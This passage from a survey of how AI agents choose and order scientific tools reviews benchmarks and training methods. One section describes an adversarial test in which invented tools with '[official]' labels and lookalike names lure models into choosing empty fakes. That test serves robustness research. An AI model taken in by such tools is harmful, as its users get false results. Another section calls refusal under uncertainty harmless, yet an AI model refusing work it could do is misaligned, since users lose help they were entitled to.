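Choosing repeatedly is also harder, at least for models without practice. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of showing tools to Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model. The 104 tasks used general-purpose MCP servers, such as those for web search, files and business software, and a model judge scored each result from 0 to 10. Kimi scored 4.38 with every tool description loaded at the start, 4.11 when it opened one server at a time, and 3.62 when it first saw only tool names and had to ask for the full descriptions it wanted.

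A small model, Qwen3-4B, also did worse with the list of names (2.36) than with whole servers (2.73). Reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, raised its score with the list of names to 3.48. The score reached 4.15 when Gupta and colleagues also had the model write its tool calls as Python code and used grading criteria specific to each task. Step-by-step loading used less text even before training, but the small model needed training to use the method well.

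*SciToolAgent-Evo* (2026) reports more favorable results for an agent that acquires scientific tools as it works. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the agent's overall score fell from 67.2 to 56.2 when it could no longer request tools. The drop was small on the first of four levels of questions (85.7 to 81.9) and much larger on the third (60.8 to 43.5). Removing the step that reorders search results lowered the overall score by only 4.1 points.

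None of these experiments compares a Biomni-style selector with step-by-step choice on the same scientific tasks. An agent can combine the two by starting with a preselected set of tools and requesting more when a result shows they are needed. This is probably safer for research, because early results often change the plan.

### Five kinds of selection error

The porous-crystal question shows how a choice can go wrong:

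| Error | Example | Will the software report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Predicting whether a crystal survives the removal of solvent, when the question is about heat | No, if the inputs are valid |
| Missing tool | Leaving out the converter from CIF to SMILES | Often, when a later tool rejects its input |
| Unnecessary tool | Looking up the same price twice | No |
| Invented tool | Calling a CIF-to-CAS converter that doesn't exist | Yes, if the call goes through MCP |
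| No tool where one was needed | Stating the thermal stability from memory | No |

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, measured several of these errors. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, has 1,024 tasks in 256 conversations. It uses ordinary online services, such as weather reports and document tools, so its error rates may not carry over to science. A quarter of the tasks need one tool call, a quarter need several, a quarter need only a reply, and in the last quarter the model should ask the user for more information.

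The published error rates are easy to misread. They are shares of each model's failures, so they add up to 100% for good and bad models alike. Multiplying them by each model's failure rate gives shares of all tasks:

| Model | Tasks correct | Refused | Wrong tool or missing information | Redundant call | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Thinking | 61.0% | 9.6% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 1.9% |
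| Claude-4-Sonnet | 56.5% | 4.1% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| Grok-4 | 50.1% | 1.9% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 | 49.1% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 16.1% | 1.9% |

Yu and colleagues distinguish "cautious" models, which tend to refuse when unsure, from "eager" ones, which tend to guess. Gemini refused about three times as often as it chose a wrong tool, while Grok-4 chose a wrong tool about six times as often as it refused. A researcher will usually prefer a cautious model, because a refusal is obvious and does little harm, while a wrong tool can cause an error that goes unnoticed. Gemini also got the most tasks right, so caution didn't reduce overall accuracy in this test.

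The wrong-tool category also includes missing information, so it overstates how often a model picked the wrong tool. The rate of stopping early is the benchmark's closest measure of missing tools. Unnecessary calls were common in all four models and also occurred in tasks that needed only a reply. Grok-4 handled 66.0% of those tasks correctly, compared with 94.9% for Gemini. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better, but the tendency to refuse or guess is worth measuring in any model.

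The ATHENA-R1 paper reports an extreme case of a model not using its tools. On a test of 456 patient cases in which the right drug depends on details such as pregnancy or other medication, GPT-5 scored 72.2% without tools. With optional access to 212 tools, it used them in 1% of cases and scored 66.9%. The tool results can't explain the drop, since the model requested them in only about five cases. The text added to the prompt might explain it, or it might be chance.

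When GPT-5 had to call a tool on every question, it scored 70.2%, still below its score without tools. Failing to call a tool was therefore only part of the problem. The model also had to choose helpful calls and use the results well.

None of these tests separately measures how often models invent tools. MCP catches calls to invented tools, but agents that write their own code are more exposed, because code can include a made-up result as easily as a made-up function. The unreproducible findings in HeurekaBench arose this way, and human reviewers were needed to detect them.

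### The effect of the menu

A distractor is a tool on the menu that looks relevant but is wrong or unnecessary for the task. In *ToolMenuBench*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tested how distractors and menu size affect an agent. They wrote synthetic tools for calendars, email, files and contacts, and added distractors to make registries of 25, 100 and 250 tools. The distractors included near-duplicates, tools that accept the same inputs but do something else, and tools that are useful only later in the task. They ran seven models on the same 30 tasks with six methods for choosing which tools to show.

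Here are the results with a mixture of distractors, averaged over the models and the three registry sizes:

| Tools shown at each step | Average number shown | Tasks completed | Wrong-tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 125 | 32.1% | 2.78 |
| Top 5 by keyword | 4.8 | 22.1% | 2.56 |
| Top 10 by keyword | 9.5 | 22.4% | 2.59 |
| Tools whose requirements are already met | 26.0 | 24.0% | 3.40 |
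| Tools on any path to the goal | 26.2 | 24.0% | 3.40 |
| Tools needed for the next step | 1.0 | 85.7% | 0.53 |

Shortening the list of tools is not enough by itself to improve results. Using keyword matching to cut the list from 125 tools to five lowered the completion rate by ten percentage points, presumably because it often removed the right tool. Even a shorter list containing only tools that were ready to run did worse than the full list.

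The strong result in the last row is weak evidence of how well models choose, because the method behind it, causal minimal tool filtering, makes the choice for them. It uses a hand-written record of what each tool requires and produces to calculate which tool must come next, and it shows the model about one tool on average. Babu and Iyer report that its success rate stays stable from 25 tools to 250, as expected, since the model sees about one tool in either case.

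They also tested six kinds of distractor separately. For each kind, they report results only for the best filtering method, which was always this one, with 84.4% to 90.6% of tasks completed. Because the filter hides most distractors, these figures don't show which kind confuses a model most.

Some models failed tasks even when they had only one tool to choose from. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nova 2 Lite completed every task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.2% and Nova 2 Pro 67.8%. Confusion between similar tools can hardly explain these failures, which probably have more to do with how a model formats its calls or decides that it has finished.

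For a scientific registry, the test mainly supports recording what each tool requires and produces, as SciToolAgent's graph does. But the synthetic tools had complete and correct records, which few real registries have.

### A statistical bound on correct choice

ToolMenuBench's distractors are fixed in advance. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, instead generate distractors that adapt to the model's choices. Their method, LLMCert-T, estimates how often a model still chooses correctly under this pressure. It starts with 300 tools from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general benchmark with no particular connection to science. Each trial then runs as follows:

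1. A language model invents five tools that seem to fit the user's request. They have names and descriptions but do nothing.
2. A program adds labels such as "v2" or "[official]" and can swap letters for lookalikes, so that a name resembles that of a real tool.
3. A search selects ten tools from the enlarged registry, and the model under test picks one.
4. The generator sees this choice and replaces its five tools with new ones.

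The cycle repeats for ten rounds. If *J*ᵣ is 1 when the choice in round *r* would satisfy the request and 0 when it wouldn't, the outcome of the trial is

*Z* = *J*₁ × *J*₂ × … × *J*₁₀

One bad choice thus makes the whole trial a failure. Yeon and colleagues run *n* = 1,000 trials, count the successes *s*, and calculate an upper limit *p*ᵤ on the true success rate by solving

Σⱼ₌₀ˢ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ᵤʲ (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

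If the true success rate were *p*ᵤ, there would be only a 5% chance of getting as few successes as the test did. A limit of 0.20 corresponds to about 180 successes in 1,000 trials. We can say with 95% confidence that the model's true success rate is at most *p*ᵤ, but this doesn't guarantee any minimum level of performance.

Without the invented tools, the four models in the main test chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time. With them, the upper limit on the success rate fell to about 20%. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the first figure is for a single choice and the second requires ten correct choices in a row. If the rounds were independent, a model that chose correctly 85% of the time in each round would get all ten right about 20% of the time. The results by round are a fairer guide. For Llama-3.1 8B, the limit was 81% with no invented tools, 50% after one round with five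 plausible fakes, 30% after five rounds and 20% after ten.

The search caused only part of the problem. When Yeon and colleagues made sure the candidates included a suitable tool, accuracy without fakes rose to 95%, but the limit after ten rounds was still only 0.43. The model often picked a fake tool even when the right one was available. In one example, it chose an empty tool named "TimeBridge Pro [official]" over a working booking tool in nine rounds out of ten. Five defenses helped only a little, and the best raised the limit from 0.20 to 0.30.

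These results come from small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may be harder to fool. The generator was also designed to mislead, whereas contributors to a curated scientific registry don't try to. It did less harm without feedback from the model's choices, and the limit was 0.37 to 0.43. Still, an agent that uses open MCP registries could encounter misleading tools. Labels like "v2" are also common on genuine scientific software, where they don't indicate whether a program suits the question.

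### Training on examples of correct calls

Training a model on many requests, each paired with the right tool call, can improve its selection. *BioTool* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of this kind for biomedicine. It covers 34 tools with 124 functions from NCBI, Ensembl and UniProt, three major sources of genetic and protein data.

To build the dataset, they first generated calls from the official documentation, ran them, and kept those that returned useful data. For each call, a language model then wrote questions that the call would answer, without naming the tool. A second model removed questions that the data didn't help to answer, and people with training in bioinformatics checked the rest. This left 7,040 question-call pairs, of which 1,408 were used as the test set.

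The main score, from 0 to 100, uses embeddings to measure how similar the data returned by the model's call is to the data returned by the reference call. A failed call scores zero. Training raised the small model Qwen3-4B from 63.1 to 93.6. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, scored 81.4, and GPT-5.1 scored 55.4. Only 42.4% of the trained model's calls returned exactly the reference data, but that is far more than Claude's 6.5%.

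Qwen3-4B led GPT-5.1-Codex by 37 points in the first test, but by only 0.6 points (84.1 to 83.5) in a second test, where every function was absent from the training data. Most of the benefit of training therefore seems to come from learning particular functions, which is more useful to a laboratory with a stable set of databases than to one whose registry keeps growing. The second test has no results for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest competitors in the first.

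BioTool also doesn't score the choice of tool separately from the inputs, and much of the trained model's gain is in the inputs. For a question about a goat population, Claude chose the right function but entered the species as "goat", which the database rejected. The trained model entered "capra_hircus". Every question needs only one call, so the test doesn't cover choosing a set of tools.

Human graders also judged the final answers. GPT-5.1 with the trained tool caller won 84.5% of comparisons against GPT-5.1 without tools, counting each tie as half a win. The version without tools was instructed to give its best plausible answer and not to admit that it couldn't look something up. This probably made its answers worse, so the margin is likely too large.

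### Reinforcement learning

Training on examples teaches a model to copy a particular tool call, even when another would have worked as well. Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own attempts and rewards the good ones. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trains a model to check scientific claims with visual tools. It explains that a prompt alone is often not enough because the model can fail at deciding whether it needs a tool, picking the right type, supplying valid inputs or using the result in its answer.

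*ToolSciVer* and ATHENA-R1 both use group relative policy optimization. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ. The training algorithm then calculates how much better or worse the attempt was than the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

If four attempts earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their values of *A* are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the choices in the first attempt more likely and those in the last less likely, while limits on each update keep the model from changing too abruptly. Nobody has to specify the correct tool, so attempts that use different but equally suitable databases can both earn a reward. But *A* applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless call in an otherwise good attempt also becomes more likely.

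ATHENA-R1's rewards partly discourage answering from memory, by favoring evidence gathering, and making unnecessary tool calls, by favoring less repetition. They also favor correct answers, valid formatting, reasoning in several steps, and inputs based on known information.

Before this stage, the model learned from examples. A group of agents generated 85,340 worked solutions containing 281,695 tool calls, all based on drugs approved in the United States since 1939. On the 456 patient cases, accuracy developed as follows:

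| Stage | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 39.2% | |
| After training on worked solutions | 66.5% | 27.3 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.8% | 8.3 points |

For these figures, the model matched its own written answer to one of the multiple-choice options. When GPT-5 did the matching instead, ATHENA-R1 scored 82.9%, and this is the score to compare with GPT-5's own 72.2%. On 3,168 questions about drugs approved in 2024, which the developers had kept out of the training data, ATHENA-R1 scored 94.7% and GPT-5 without tools scored 76.9%.

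The gains are large, but they don't directly measure tool selection. Gao, Noori and colleagues appear to have tested the untrained model without tools. If so, some of the 27.3-point gain comes from having access to tools. The test questions come from official drug labels, which ATHENA-R1's tools can retrieve, so the agent can often answer by finding the right page and reading it correctly, which isn't possible for many research questions.

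General training in tool use didn't help with these cases. ToolACE-8B and WattTool-8B, two models with this training, scored 13.4% and 5.9% when given the same 212 tools.

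## Putting the chosen tools in order

A tool can't run until its inputs exist, which determines most of the order in a tool chain. The five tools in the porous-crystal example can be arranged in 120 ways, but only 20 keep the two converters and the price lookup in the right sequence, so an agent that ordered the tools at random would fail five times out of six. A benchmark that accepted only one of the 20 valid orders would mark many good chains as wrong.

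A dependency graph records these constraints. It has a point for every tool and a link from tool A to tool B if A's output can serve as B's input. Developers draw these graphs by hand or generate them from the tools' descriptions. They then show the graph to a language model or run a search program on it.

### SciToolAgent's hand-built graph

Ding and colleagues drew SciToolAgent's graph mainly from the tools' documentation, and experts checked it. Besides the tools, it has points for their attributes, such as purpose, input and output formats, and level of risk. Let *q* be the question and *T*ᵢ a tool. *S*(*q*, *T*ᵢ) is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and *T*ᵢ ⊕ *T*ⱼ stands for the descriptions of two tools joined into one text. The agent then works in four steps:

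1. It finds the *k* tools with the highest *S*(*q*, *T*ᵢ).
2. For each of these, it looks at every tool *T*ⱼ within *d* links in the graph and keeps the *k* with the highest *S*(*q*, *T*ᵢ ⊕ *T*ⱼ). This gives up to *k*² pairs.
3. It ranks the pairs by *S*(*q*, *T*ᵢ) × *S*(*q*, *T*ᵢ ⊕ *T*ⱼ) and keeps the top *n*.
4. It gives a language model the remaining tools and their links, and the model writes the chain.

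The default settings are *k* = 5, *d* = 3 and *n* = 10, so the agent narrows a list of at most 25 pairs to ten.

A smaller case shows how the graph brings in a format converter. Suppose the question asks only which crystals are stable above 400°C and what they cost, with *k* = 2, *d* = 3 and *n* = 3. All the similarity scores in this example are invented. The heat-stability model (0.80) and the price lookup (0.70) match the question best. Next comes a model of stability to solvent removal (0.66), which would be the wrong tool. The two converters are far behind, at 0.35 and 0.30. The graph search then produces four pairs:

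| Starting tool *T*ᵢ | *S*(*q*, *T*ᵢ) | Neighbor *T*ⱼ | *S*(*q*, *T*ᵢ ⊕ *T*ⱼ) | Product | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price lookup | 0.70 | SMILES-to-CAS converter | 0.72 | 0.504 | Yes |
| Heat-stability model | 0.80 | Crystal viewer | 0.62 | 0.496 | Yes |
| Price lookup | 0.70 | CIF-to-SMILES converter | 0.68 | 0.476 | Yes |
| Heat-stability model | 0.80 | CIF file checker | 0.55 | 0.440 | No |

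Both converters are on the list because one is one link away from the price lookup and the other is two. The published formula is ambiguous about whether the starting tools also stay on the list. If they do, the model is given five tools, leaves out the viewer, and puts the converters before the price lookup.

A converter scores high because its description is combined with that of the price lookup. "Convert SMILES to CAS" has little in common with the question until it is joined to "look up the price of a material." Every neighbor of the price lookup gets the same boost, so a converter from drug names to CAS numbers would score about as well as the one from SMILES. With five places per starting tool, it could push out a converter that the chain needs. The formula also ignores the direction and number of links between two tools, so the language model orders the tools in step 4, when it reads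 the graph. If the first search misses the price lookup, its converters will probably not turn up either.

The method handled a chain with two format conversions. Ding and colleagues asked the agent to predict and assess the product of salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. The agent predicted the product as a SMILES string, then converted it to SELFIES, another text notation for molecules, because the tool that writes descriptions of molecules reads that format. After a patent search, it converted the original SMILES string to a CAS number to look up the explosion risk.

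### The SciToolEval test

To test the agent, Ding and colleagues built SciToolEval, a set of 531 questions, of which 152 need one tool and 379 need several. They measured how often the agent completed a question, how closely its chain of tools matched an expert-verified reference plan, and how often its final answer was correct. The competing agents also ran on GPT-4o and had the full set of tools.

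SciToolAgent's overall accuracy was about 94%. On questions that needed several tools, its answer accuracy was roughly 20 percentage points higher than ReAct's and 10 points higher than Reflexion's. It also outscored ChemCrow and a similar agent, CACTUS, by 10 to 12 points. Reflexion's retries helped it finish more questions but lowered its planning score.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4o was used at every stage of the test. It wrote the questions from descriptions of the tools, so their wording is likely to be closer to those descriptions than a researcher's would be, which makes a similarity search easier. It also produced the reference answers, running in a ReAct loop with only the relevant tools available, and later graded the agents by comparing their plans and answers with the references. Three experts reviewed the questions, tool use and answers,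 which should have removed obvious mistakes but couldn't make the questions resemble those that come up in a laboratory.

Judging by how the answers were made, ReAct could solve many of these questions when it had only the right tools to choose from, so its low score with the full set probably came from the number of tools. The test is therefore good evidence that narrowing down the 500 tools before planning helps. It is weaker evidence that the graph itself helps, because an ordinary search would also have narrowed them down, and SciToolAgent also differs from ReAct in how it plans and runs tools.

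A hand-built graph also needs constant upkeep. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that having to add and update tools limits how far their graph can grow, and they suggest extracting the tool information automatically from documentation.

### Graphs from matching types

One automatic method needs only the types of each tool's inputs and outputs. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, apply it to 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Every tool has a signature that lists types such as a number, a matrix, a SMILES string or a protein structure. Their method, SciForge, draws a link from tool *u* to tool *v* if

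βᵢᵘ ≤ αⱼᵛ for some *i* and *j*

Here βᵢᵘ is the type of *u*'s *i*-th output, αⱼᵛ is the type of *v*'s *j*-th input, and ≤ means that the output's type is acceptable for the input.

The rule finds every connection that the types allow, including many that make no scientific sense. A melting point and a pressure are both numbers, so a tool that returns a melting point links to every tool that accepts a pressure. If 100 tools return a plain number and 100 others accept one, the rule creates 10,000 links, most of them meaningless. Narrower types reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. For example, a SMILES string for one ingredient of a porous crystal has the right type for the price lookup but leads to the wrong price. Shen and colleagues' tools can return units with their results, but the linking rule doesn't check them.

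Tools that work individually can fail when combined. In *MCPGen* (2026), a test based on 100 MCP projects, the best model scored 88.5% at reconstructing existing workflows. When models had to write the tools themselves, many passed their individual tests, but the best model's tools worked together in only 45% of projects.

### Training on chains from the graph

SciForge uses its graph to produce training examples, and it builds each chain backwards:

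1. It picks a final tool.
2. For each input of that tool, it lists the tools whose output has a suitable type, leaving out any that would create a loop.
3. It chooses one of them, with a preference for the usual sequence of scientific work: database query, computation, analysis, visualization.
4. It repeats the process for the chosen tool's inputs, up to a set depth. Where no tool fits, it fills in a constant, a sampled value or a default.

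In step 3, the preferred tool has a probability of 1 − ε + ε/|*C*| of being chosen, where *C* is the set of candidates, and each of the others has a probability of ε/|*C*|. With four candidates and ε = 0.2, the preferred tool is chosen 85% of the time and the others 5% each. This keeps some unusual chains in the data.

A program then runs the chain forwards. If a call fails, SciForge corrects the inputs, runs the tool again and keeps both attempts as an example of recovery. Finally, a language model writes a question that the chain answers. It hides the intermediate results by replacing numbers with descriptions, so a turbidity of 47.3 becomes "slightly cloudy".

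Running the chain removes combinations that crash, but a chain that enters a melting point as a pressure can still run if the number is in range. A language model could well write a plausible question for that chain. Shen and colleagues reduce the risk by giving the question writer a set of scientific rules for each field, but it's unclear how many of the 11,074 training examples make scientific sense.

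The training raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3-VL-8B from 23.4% to 30.1% on Shen and colleagues' own benchmark. Nearly all of the improvement was on longer chains. Success rose from 7.0% to 20.3% on tasks with at least eight steps, but only from 44.4% to 45.5% on those with three or fewer. This would be expected if the model had learned to keep track of dependencies. However, there are only 79 of the longest tasks, so the gain on them amounts to about ten tasks. The published scores also come from the best of several saved versions of the model.

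The score depended heavily on the type of training data. It was 26.6% without the recovery examples. Training on everyday tools such as calendars and web search gave 18.5%, which was lower than the score with no training. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the graph, because neither includes a model trained on chains assembled another way.

### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

An agent can call a relevant tool too early. The price lookup belongs in the crystal chain, but an agent that sees it at the start may call it with an invented CAS number. Babu and Iyer (2026) introduced causal minimal tool filtering in *ToolChoiceConfusion* to prevent this, and the method did best in their ToolMenuBench test.

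The filter needs a record of each tool's preconditions *R* (the information it requires) and effects *E* (the information it produces). The state *s* is everything known so far. A tool can run if *R* ⊆ *s*, and running it changes the state to *s* ∪ *E*. A breadth-first search tries all chains of one tool, then all chains of two, and so on until a chain produces a state that contains the goal. The filter then gives the model only the first tool of that chain, and repeats the search after every call.

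To find the crystal's price, the search starts from a state that contains only the CIF file. The shortest chain to the goal has three tools, and the filter shows the model the first, the CIF-to-SMILES converter. Once the state includes a SMILES string, the filter shows the SMILES-to-CAS converter. It shows the price lookup only once the state includes a CAS number.

Babu and Iyer ran four models on 102 synthetic tasks involving calendars, email and files, with a registry of 100 tools:

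| Tools shown at each step | Average number shown | Tasks completed | Wrong-tool calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Top 5 by keyword | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Top 10 by keyword | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool that can run now | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest chain | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool on that chain | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

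Hiding premature tools seems to contribute very little to this result. An agent that saw the whole shortest chain, including tools it didn't need yet, completed just as many tasks. Even with every tool visible, agents took premature actions, such as sending or deleting something, only 0.03 times per task. Nearly all of the benefit comes from knowing the shortest chain, which typically had only two or three tools.

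Stronger models gained less from the filter. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools available, so the filter mainly reduced the amount of text it had to process. Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion rate rose from 48% to 94% with the filter.

A method that looks for the shortest chain can leave out steps that belong in a good scientific analysis, because later tools often don't strictly require them. In the study of aging muscle, a program that compares gene activity will accept a table that still contains damaged cells. If the program's record lists its input only as "gene counts", the shortest chain skips the cleaning step and runs without an error. To prevent this, the record would have to list "cleaned gene counts", so whoever writes it has to know good practice in the field.

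Babu and Iyer also allow for costs and risks. The filter can minimize

Σ *c*ᵢ + λ Σ risk(ρᵢ)

over the tools in the chain, where *c*ᵢ is the cost of a tool, ρᵢ is its risk level, and λ sets how much risk counts. This could steer an agent toward a cheaper simulation. But the sum is the same for every order of the same tools, so it can't tell the agent to run the quick stability prediction before the slow simulation.

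### Leaving the order to a planning program

In a related approach, a separate program orders the tools instead of the language model. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) converts a tool registry into the input format of a classical planner, a search program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The language model only has to identify the user's goal. The planner then works out the steps, and the model helps carry them out.

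The planner tracks which kinds of information are available but not their values, which are unknown until the tools run. Shrestha and colleagues illustrate this with a request for the weather in Paris and Nice on Monday and in Nice on Tuesday. The planner returns one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. During the run, the language model detects that the coordinates for Nice and the date for Tuesday are missing, and proposes two more lookups. A program accepts such additions only if the rest of the plan still works.

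Actions can also make something false. If *s* is the state and *a* an action, the new state is

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

where add(*a*) is what the action makes true and del(*a*) is what it makes false. Turning off a phone's cellular service, for instance, deletes the condition that sending a message requires. Babu and Iyer's filter has no equivalent, because its state only ever grows. The same issue can arise in the crystal chain, where a tool that adjusted the positions of the atoms would make an earlier adsorption result out of date.

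Shrestha and colleagues swapped out the planner and kept the rest of the system the same, which makes theirs one of the cleaner tests of ordering. The benchmarks cover phone functions, travel bookings, general tool use and online shopping. These are the scores in percent for the small open model gpt-oss-20b:

| What decides the order | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail |
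|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, step by step | 52.3 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 47.4 |
| Language model, within the new system | 64.4 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 53.5 |
| Dependency graph, ignoring deletions | 78.1 | 57.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| Classical planner | 81.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 |

The plain dependency graph did nearly as well as the full planner. The planner was clearly better only on ToolSandbox tasks where a tool depends on a setting such as cellular service, and Shrestha and colleagues had written the rules for those tasks by hand.

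With GPT-5 mini as the language model, replacing the planner with the model's own plan lowered scores by at most 4.8 points, and the difference was statistically clear only on ToolSandbox. The strongest current models may therefore gain little from a separate planner, although Shrestha and colleagues didn't test any of them.

For a scientific registry, the main difficulty would be linking the tools. The system matches tools by the names of their inputs and outputs, and Shrestha and colleagues warn that this can miss connections or confuse them. For example, a field named "structure" could hold a protein or a crystal. Many tools don't name their outputs, as Zhang found for the MCP-Bench servers, so the system has to infer them from naming conventions or documented connections.

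If the planner searches every possible state without reaching the goal, no chain of tools that the system allows can answer the question. This by-product of the search could be valuable in research because it would expose a missing converter before the agent spent hours on simulations. The guarantee depends on the quality of the recorded links, however, and Shrestha and colleagues didn't measure how often it applies.

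### Planning the whole chain or one step at a time

SciToolAgent plans the whole chain of tools before running any of them, while a ReAct agent picks one tool at a time. Planning ahead makes a missing converter easier to spot, but neither SciToolAgent's plan nor Biomni's advance selection of tools can take new results into account.

In one of SciToolAgent's case studies, the agent couldn't have fully planned the work at the start. A user wanted to predict how well different molecules would react, and first asked which of several ways of describing the molecules gave the best predictions. The answer was electrical descriptors. The user then asked the agent to compare three learning algorithms using only those descriptors, so the second plan depended on the result of the first.

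*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of planning on 12 models. In one part, the model wrote a complete plan. In the other, it saw a partly finished task with its results so far and predicted the next one to three actions. A model judge checked whether each plan was correct and labelled the errors. The label "logic errors" includes steps in the wrong order and missing prerequisites.

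| Model | Whole plan correct | Next actions correct | Logic errors, whole plan | Logic errors, next actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 6.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 11.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 36.4% | 31.3% |

All 12 models did better at predicting the next actions than at producing a whole plan, but this doesn't show that step-by-step agents finish more tasks. A whole plan has to get everything right, while the next-action test covers only a few actions. Five independent decisions, each with an 80% chance of being correct, would all be correct only 33% of the time. Given that, the best models' whole-plan scores are rather good.

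Three strong models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all made fewer logic errors when they planned the whole chain in advance. Their most common failure in those plans was breaking an explicit instruction or constraint, rather than putting the tools in the wrong order. GPT-5 made this kind of error in 16.4% of its plans.

When Sun and colleagues added two to ten distractors (irrelevant tools that resembled the real ones), scores fell more on whole plans than on next actions. GPT-5 lost 22.0 points on whole plans and 6.7 on next actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12.3 and 0.9. A whole plan offers more chances to pick a wrong tool, and the model sees no tool results that could reveal a mistake. An agent that plans the whole chain therefore has a greater need for a tool list without distractors.

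These tests scored plans without executing them, but Sun and colleagues also had three models carry out 200 tasks from each of two benchmarks. On ToolSandbox, writing a plan first changed the score by between −1.6 and +2.9 points compared with starting work directly. When Gemini 3 Pro criticized the plan and the original model revised it, scores rose by another 3.4 to 5.5 points. Part of this gain may be because Gemini 3 Pro is a stronger planner than the models it was helping.

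Results from programming also suggest that a plan helps more when a more capable model writes it. In *DCAS* (2026), the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8% of a set of coding tasks with no plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) compared ReAct with agents that simulate the results of their actions before taking them. ReAct scored best for fulfilling the task, but it made the most calls and had the lowest share of successful ones, at 77.7%. It is therefore a reasonable choice when a failed call wastes a second, but a poor one when it wastes a night on a supercomputer. A sensible compromise for research is to plan the chain in advance, which reveals missing converters, and then revise the rest of the plan after each important result.

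### Dependencies across servers

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents connect tools from different MCP servers. Its 104 tasks use 28 real servers. Of these tasks, 56 need one server, 30 need two and 18 need three. Each task also comes with ten irrelevant servers, which add more than 100 distractor tools.

In one example, a user wants to know why melanoma patients with the BRAF V600E mutation become resistant to treatment. The user asks for the mutation's frequency, influential papers, open clinical trials and reports of side effects, but names no tools. The agent has up to 20 rounds and can call several tools in each.

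A model judge, o4-mini, reads the task and a summary of what the agent did, then rates its "dependency awareness", meaning whether it respected the constraints between tools. The ratings run from 1 to 10, and Wang and colleagues rescale them to between 0 and 1. The results below are for seven of the 20 models:

| Model | Calls in the correct format | Dependency awareness, one server | Dependency awareness, several servers |
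|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 0.627 | 0.676 |
| o3 | 99.9% | 0.589 | 0.596 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 0.530 | 0.555 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.8% | 0.594 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.3% | 0.578 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 0.406 | 0.404 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 0.224 | 0.217 |

Most of these models almost always wrote their calls correctly, and 99.1% of GPT-5's calls ran without an error. But GPT-5's dependency score averaged only 0.649. (The paper's discussion gives 0.76, which doesn't match any of its tables.) An agent can evidently call its tools correctly and still handle the connections between them badly.

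Extra servers seem to hurt tool choice more than ordering in the two weaker models that Wang and colleagues use as examples. With several servers instead of one, Llama 3.1 8B's score for choosing suitable tools fell from 0.377 to 0.321, while its dependency score hardly changed. Nova Micro's score for choosing tools fell from 0.550 to 0.449, while its dependency score rose slightly. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the decline of weaker models on multi-server tasks mainly to dependencies and to running steps in parallel.

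Every model did poorly at avoiding redundant steps and running independent steps in parallel, and the best average score was 0.359. In the crystal chain, an agent with this weakness might wait for the slow adsorption simulation to finish before converting any file formats.

The dependency score is a rating, so GPT-5's 0.649 doesn't mean it broke 35% of the constraints. The judge also relies on an analysis of each task's dependencies that o4-mini itself produced, although people inspected the tasks. The paper's introduction lists dependency order among its rule-based checks, but the three checks it defines cover only tool names, input formats and runtime errors.

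Better planning can raise dependency awareness scores, at least for some models. *SPIN* (2026) adds a structured planning stage and tests it on 18 of the two-server tasks. Scores rose from 2.39 to 3.49 with a GPT-OSS model and from 2.28 to 2.63 with Llama 4 Maverick, presumably on the ten-point scale. *MCP-Cosmos*, however, concludes that simulating actions in advance is not enough to improve dependency awareness much.

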